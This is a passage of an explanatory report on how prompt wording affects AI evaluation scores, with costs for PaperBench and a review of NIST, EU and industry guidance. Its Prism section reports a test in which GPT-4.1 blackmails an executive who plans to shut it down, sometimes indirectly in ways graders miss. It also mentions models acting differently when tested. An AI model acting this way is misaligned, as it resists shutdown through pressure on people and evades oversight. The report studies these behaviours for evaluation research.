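All these measures assume that every variant specifies the same task, and a single faulty variant can badly distort them. Messing tested four versions of an MMLU prompt. Accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth version omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran too long and got cut off. If Messing had kept that version and marked the cut-off responses as wrong, the prompt's share would have been 70%.

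Messing therefore requires variants to keep the same task or grading rubric, inserted material, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. For an ML research task, the fixed elements would include the metric, the file locations, the time limit and any rules about permitted methods. An evaluator who wants to study one of these should test it separately from the paraphrases.

Language models can write the variants, but someone should check them. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo produce about 5,000 instruction templates in three ways: rephrasing an existing instruction, describing the task and then writing new instructions from the description in one reply, and doing the same over several calls. A person judged 90% of the templates valid for one benchmark and 84% for another.

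Removing the invalid templates barely changed the ranking of models, so Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that manual checking may be unnecessary. That is reasonable with around 200 templates per task, because one bad template hardly affects the average. It doesn't apply to an ML research benchmark where the evaluator can run only five templates, since one bad template could then change the average substantially.

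The hurried-typing paraphrases are the last of four levels that Rabanser and colleagues defined. The mild level changes synonyms and formality, the medium level reorders information, and the strong level rewrites the text as conversation. Their automatic clean-up removed formatting debris and any paraphrase shorter than 10 characters, but it could not detect missing facts. The strong level also allows information to become implicit, which conflicts with the requirement that nothing be lost. The airline request that left out checking in the three bags came from the strong level.

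For a long task statement, a more careful procedure would start with a list of every fact and requirement in the original. The writer would then reword the sentences but leave file names, numbers and code unchanged. A second person, who had seen only the new version, would list what it requires, and any difference from the original list would disqualify the variant. The evaluator should finish these checks before running any variants, because seeing a low score could tempt them to discard a variant as faulty.

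The result also applies only to the kind of variants the evaluator wrote. Five paraphrases by one language model may all have the same style, so their scores could vary much less than scores on prompts by five human authors. Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the prompts. An evaluator could give several people the same list of facts and ask each to write the instructions independently, which would better estimate what score a different author's prompt would have produced.

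### Automating the tests with Prism

Prism is a scaffold that automates experiments on evaluations, including experiments that change their prompts. It runs on Claude Code and Inspect, an open-source toolkit for evaluations. One agent states a hypothesis and directs three others. The first finds the exact text to change and proposes control conditions, the second runs the different versions, and the third compares the transcripts. The directing agent then revises the hypothesis and starts another round.

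In one case, Prism studied a test in which GPT-4.1 handles email for a fictional company and may blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. One sentence in the system prompt encourages the model to work independently. Prism scheduled 40 runs for each of three conditions: the original prompt, the prompt with that sentence deleted, and the prompt with it replaced by a neutral sentence of similar length about who maintains the company's workspace. Prism included the replacement because deleting the sentence also shortens the prompt. If the replacement had the same effect as the deletion, the cause would be the disturbance to the prompt, not the loss of encouragement.

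Prism also noticed that the experiment can fail to delete the sentence. The experiment searches for the sentence's exact text, so a difference of one hyphen would leave the prompt unchanged. The evaluator would then compare two identical prompts and conclude that the sentence has no effect. Any automated test of wording should confirm that the text changed before it starts the runs.

The investigation found that small changes to the prompt led GPT-4.1 to use more indirect forms of blackmail, such as asking an ally to apply the pressure. The test's graders missed many of these because they checked for a threat sent directly to the executive. A change in wording can therefore alter the measured blackmail rate by shifting behaviour to forms the graders don't detect. An ML research benchmark could have a similar fault if a new prompt led agents to save good results somewhere the grader doesn't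 check.

Automation makes variants easy to write and check, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to run them. The blackmail test needs one reply per run, whereas 40 runs of each of three conditions on a single MLE-bench competition would take 2,880 GPU hours. A program that keeps proposing new hypotheses will also find some differences by chance. To address this in the blackmail study, Prism treated a pattern found in 25 transcripts from one round as a hypothesis to test with new runs in the next.

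## Whether evaluators should report that variance

Most evaluators would have to pay for extra runs to report how much their scores depend on wording. Whether those runs are worth the money depends partly on how readers will use the score.

### What the score is for

A lab that wants to know whether a model could do ML research unaided needs to estimate the most the model can do, because someone else may later write a better prompt than the lab did. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute. That figure covers tools and scaffolds as well as prompts, but it shows how far a lab could underestimate a model by testing it with a careless set-up.

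When a score will decide whether a model needs safeguards, the evaluator should report the best prompt's score on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Suppose a lab adds safeguards to any model that scores above 50%. Its chosen prompt scores 53% on held-out tasks, and the average over five prompts is 42%. The lab should act on the 53%, since anyone with access to the model could use that prompt. The spread across prompts matters less here, but AISI points out that malicious users differ in their ability to elicit a model's capabilities, so an evaluator might also want to know what score a less skilled prompt writer would get.

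To compare models, an evaluator needs each model's score with a shared prompt and with a prompt tuned for that model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends always grading every model the same way but allows prompts to differ, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one. If the models rank in the same order with both kinds of prompt, readers can trust the ranking more. On PaperBench, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks when the scaffold changed, so a comparison must report both orders.

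To predict how an agent will perform in ordinary use, an evaluator needs to average its scores over the kinds of requests people write. Averaging over paraphrases of a complete benchmark prompt would probably give too high a score, because real requests often leave out information, and missing information mattered more than style in Kim and colleagues' coding experiments. The International Network also warns that a model may behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested. An evaluator who wants to predict how an agent would work for a company's data team should therefore remove the statement in MLE-bench's instruction file that the agent is participating in MLE-bench.

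### What a single prompt leaves out

The main argument for reporting the variance is that ordinary error bars omit it. Starace and colleagues gave Claude's PaperBench score as 21.0% with a standard error of 0.8 points, which measures variation between repeated runs with the BasicAgent scaffold. With the IterativeAgent scaffold, Claude scored 4.9 points lower, about six times that standard error. Wording may not explain the whole drop, but a reader who took 0.8 points as the full uncertainty about how well Claude replicates papers would be far too confident.

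The other argument for reporting the variance is that a developer can try several prompts and publish only the highest score. Scores for several prompts show whether a published score is typical or unusually high, but a developer could also choose which prompts to include. Readers therefore need to know how many prompts the developer tried, including any it left out.

### The price on PaperBench

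Starace and colleagues estimated in 2025 that running o1 in IterativeAgent on one paper for 12 hours costs about $400 in API charges, and grading the result costs another $66. At those rates, three runs on each of 20 papers would cost about $28,000, and doing this for each of five variants would cost about $140,000. Neither total includes GPU costs. The totals would differ for other models, but testing five variants this way would still cost five times as much as testing one.

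The table compares four cheaper designs by cost and by the smallest difference between two variants that could be distinguished from run-to-run noise, taken as two standard errors. The noise estimate comes from o1's three runs of the benchmark in BasicAgent, which imply a standard deviation of about 8 points per run, so the last column is approximate.

| Design | Runs | Cost | Difference that would stand out |
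|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 20 papers, three runs each | 60 | $27,960 | None, as there is only one prompt |
| Three variants, 20 papers, one run each | 60 | $27,960 | About 5 points |
| One prompt as in the first row, plus four variants on 5 papers with three runs each | 120 | $55,920 | About 6 points |
| Five variants, 20 papers, three runs each | 300 | $139,800 | About 3 points |

The second design adds only the work of writing and checking two extra variants to an ordinary evaluation. It also makes the average score depend less on one author's phrasing. But with one run per paper, evaluators can't separate the effect of wording on a particular paper from chance.

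The third design keeps the ordinary score and adds a check on a subset of papers. This check would probably reveal an effect as large as the 11 points that o1 gained from IterativeAgent, but it could miss the effect of a phrase that matters only on the other 15 papers. The evaluator should choose the subset before seeing any results, to avoid favouring papers where the wording makes little difference.

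The full design is hard to justify on PaperBench. If a faithful paraphrase changes the average by a point or two, as the coding results suggest, even $140,000 wouldn't buy enough runs to detect it. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 120 runs per variant, or roughly $285,000 for five variants. The cheaper designs can't detect a difference that small either, but they can show that wording doesn't change the score by as much as 10 points, which is often all a reader needs to know.

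Evaluators have limited scope to cut the cost of each run. Starace and colleagues describe an experimental version of their judge that costs about a tenth as much, but grading is only 14% of the total, so five variants would still cost about $122,000. They also suggest that runs could be shorter, since o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour. Shorter runs would suit some comparisons of wording but not others. For example, telling an agent to keep working until the time limit can't have much effect if the run ends before the agent would have stopped.

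PaperBench Code-Dev, a lighter version of the benchmark, grades only whether the agent's code appears correct, without running it. Starace and colleagues expect each run to cost about half as much and grading to cost $10 per paper, which would bring the cost of five variants down to about $63,000. But o1's scores on the two versions correlate at only 0.48, so Code-Dev scores account for less than a quarter of the variation in full PaperBench scores. Code-Dev could show whether a new prompt leads an agent to write more of the required code, but not whether the agent followed an instruction to test its reproduction script.

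### Objections other than cost

Benchmark users also want to compare this year's models with last year's, and changing the prompts could make that impossible. OpenAI has postponed repairs to MLE-bench's defective tasks for a similar reason. An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by keeping the original prompt as one of the variants and still publishing its score separately. The International Network recommends version numbers for evaluations, and an evaluator could number the set of variants the same way.

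Keeping the same prompt doesn't guarantee comparability either. Developers may have trained later models on text that includes a well-known benchmark's instructions, which could help those models in a way that a new paraphrase wouldn't. Graders and datasets also change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its safety evaluation scores are generally not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, and instead gives new comparison scores for some older models. Re-evaluating each older model on PaperBench would cost another $28,000, so keeping the original prompt is much cheaper.

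A harder objection is that nobody has a principled way to choose the prompt variants. Standard errors from repeated runs have a clear meaning because anyone can run the same prompt again, but the spread across variants depends on who wrote them. An evaluator could write five nearly identical prompts to make a score look dependable, or include a confusing one to dismiss a bad result.

The single prompt in an ordinary evaluation is an arbitrary choice too, and readers can't see how it affected the score. An evaluator can reduce the room for manipulation by publishing the variants and the rules for writing them. The International Network treats preregistration (writing down and approving the experiments before testing the model) as best practice. If that plan included the variants, readers could notice if the evaluator later dropped an inconvenient one.

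The strongest objection to reporting this variance is that it may be too small to matter. Casual rewording made no statistically significant difference in Kim and colleagues' coding experiments, and one round of paraphrasing did not change PentestEval's main conclusions. If wording matters this little, evaluators could learn more by spending money on extra tasks or runs instead of on testing different wordings.

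Researchers at Princeton University take the opposite view in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), describing agents as vulnerable to trivial changes in the wording of instructions. Their evidence is the study by Rabanser and colleagues, in which some paraphrases changed the information as well as the wording. They were also recommending their own framework. Kim and colleagues' result is the better guide to the effect of neutral rewording, although it comes from coding tasks.

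A small average effect can still matter in a close comparison. Anthropic's extra sentences raised Claude Opus 4.6's coding score by about half a point, enough to move it past Opus 4.5. An evaluator can reasonably skip testing paraphrased prompts when reporting a 10-point difference between two models, but a claim that one model leads by a single point needs evidence that the lead doesn't depend on the prompt. The work of gathering that evidence is a good reason not to make the claim.

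Adding tasks, when possible, is usually better than adding prompt wordings, because a benchmark's choice of tasks can add much more uncertainty than its wording. But evaluators often can't do this. Each PaperBench rubric, for example, took several weeks to write and check. Adding runs is easier, and those runs needn't all use the same prompt.

A benchmark's developers could also save other evaluators much of the work by measuring the variance once, with two or three different models, and publishing the result. Later evaluators could cite that estimate, but they would still need to check a few variants when testing a new kind of model, because a prompt's effect can depend on the model. A finding that wording made no difference would be worth publishing too. AISI's researchers already share negative as well as positive elicitation results with one another so that colleagues don't repeat experiments.

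### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. According to the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices cover AI agents as well as language models. NIST invited comments until the end of March.

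According to the Princeton researchers' comment, the draft's statistical advice covers two sources of variation: randomness in the model's output and the choice of test items. NIST also notes in the draft that prompt format can introduce variation the analysis may not account for, and discusses sensitivity analyses. The researchers asked NIST to go further and tell evaluators to test rephrased prompts and report how much performance changes. They also wanted several runs per task to be a basic requirement.

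The International Network's guidance, published in July 2026, concentrates on how evaluators choose a prompt. It says evaluators should record every change they make, the reason for it and its effect on the results, keep a list of the settings they discarded, and report a measure of uncertainty. It doesn't tell them to reword the final prompt and report how much the scores vary, but the records it asks for would show how many prompts they tried.

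Some of the advice is hard to apply to ML research benchmarks. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark's items to tune prompts and keeping 20% to 30% for the reported score, though it stresses that the number of items matters more than the percentages. On PaperBench, this split would leave only four to six papers for the reported score. With three runs on each of five papers, variation between runs alone would give a standard error of about 2 points, twice as large as with all 20 papers. Tuning on the two separate development papers would leave more of the benchmark for the reported score, but two papers give little evidence about which prompt is better.

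The guidance also formally excludes agents, although it treats many of its practices as relevant to them. For agents, it refers evaluators to other work, including METR's example protocol and the paper by Rabanser and colleagues. It leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize, such as whether to test five variants or add a third run per task, and whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

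AISI's protocol is designed to find what a model can do. It covers setting a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test data out of tuning, and trying every prompting technique that could improve performance. An evaluator who follows it should find a strong prompt and a fair estimate of how much that prompt improves on the baseline. The protocol is not designed to measure how an average prompt performs. AISI also describes current elicitation methods as inconsistent and hard to transfer between models.

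The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps developers comply with the AI Act. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (that results hold outside the test conditions) and reproducibility. Scores from several realistic prompts would be useful evidence of external validity, and publishing the exact prompts would help others reproduce the result. But the requirements are broad, so developers can support their claims in other ways.

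### What developers publish

Developers already publish some results for more than one prompt. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares the model's handling of harmful requests with and without the system prompt used on claude.ai. The safety instructions in that prompt improved the model's responses. Both results are useful because people who use the website get that prompt, while a company building its own product on the model may not include it.

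OpenAI goes further in one respect when it tests GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. An automated attacker makes repeated attempts, and the model succeeds only if it resists all of them. OpenAI reports the model's success rate for different numbers of attempts. The purpose is to find the worst result over many prompts, which a single average would hide.

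The Astra card also has a public change log. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. On the same day, it noted changes to some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. When developers revise a prompt for an ML research benchmark, they could likewise publish the same model's score with the old and new text.

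These examples come from safety tests. The equivalent for an AI research evaluation would be to publish the system prompt and task statement, the number of prompts tried, and the scores with both a standard prompt and the tuned one. Anthropic did part of this for a coding benchmark when it reported Opus 4.6's score with and without the extra sentences.

The ARC Prize Foundation has reported two scores for one model in a way that other evaluators could copy. Its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Context management determines how much of its earlier work a model can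 still see during a long task, so the 37-point gap doesn't measure sensitivity to wording.

The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models. The 99.9% score is closer to an estimate of what Astra can do with software designed for it. Either score alone would mislead someone who needed the other. The Next Web (2026) quoted the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra "surpassed our human action-efficiency baseline on 96% of levels". The quotation doesn't name the harness, so someone who read nothing else wouldn't know that Astra scored 37 points lower in the other set-up.
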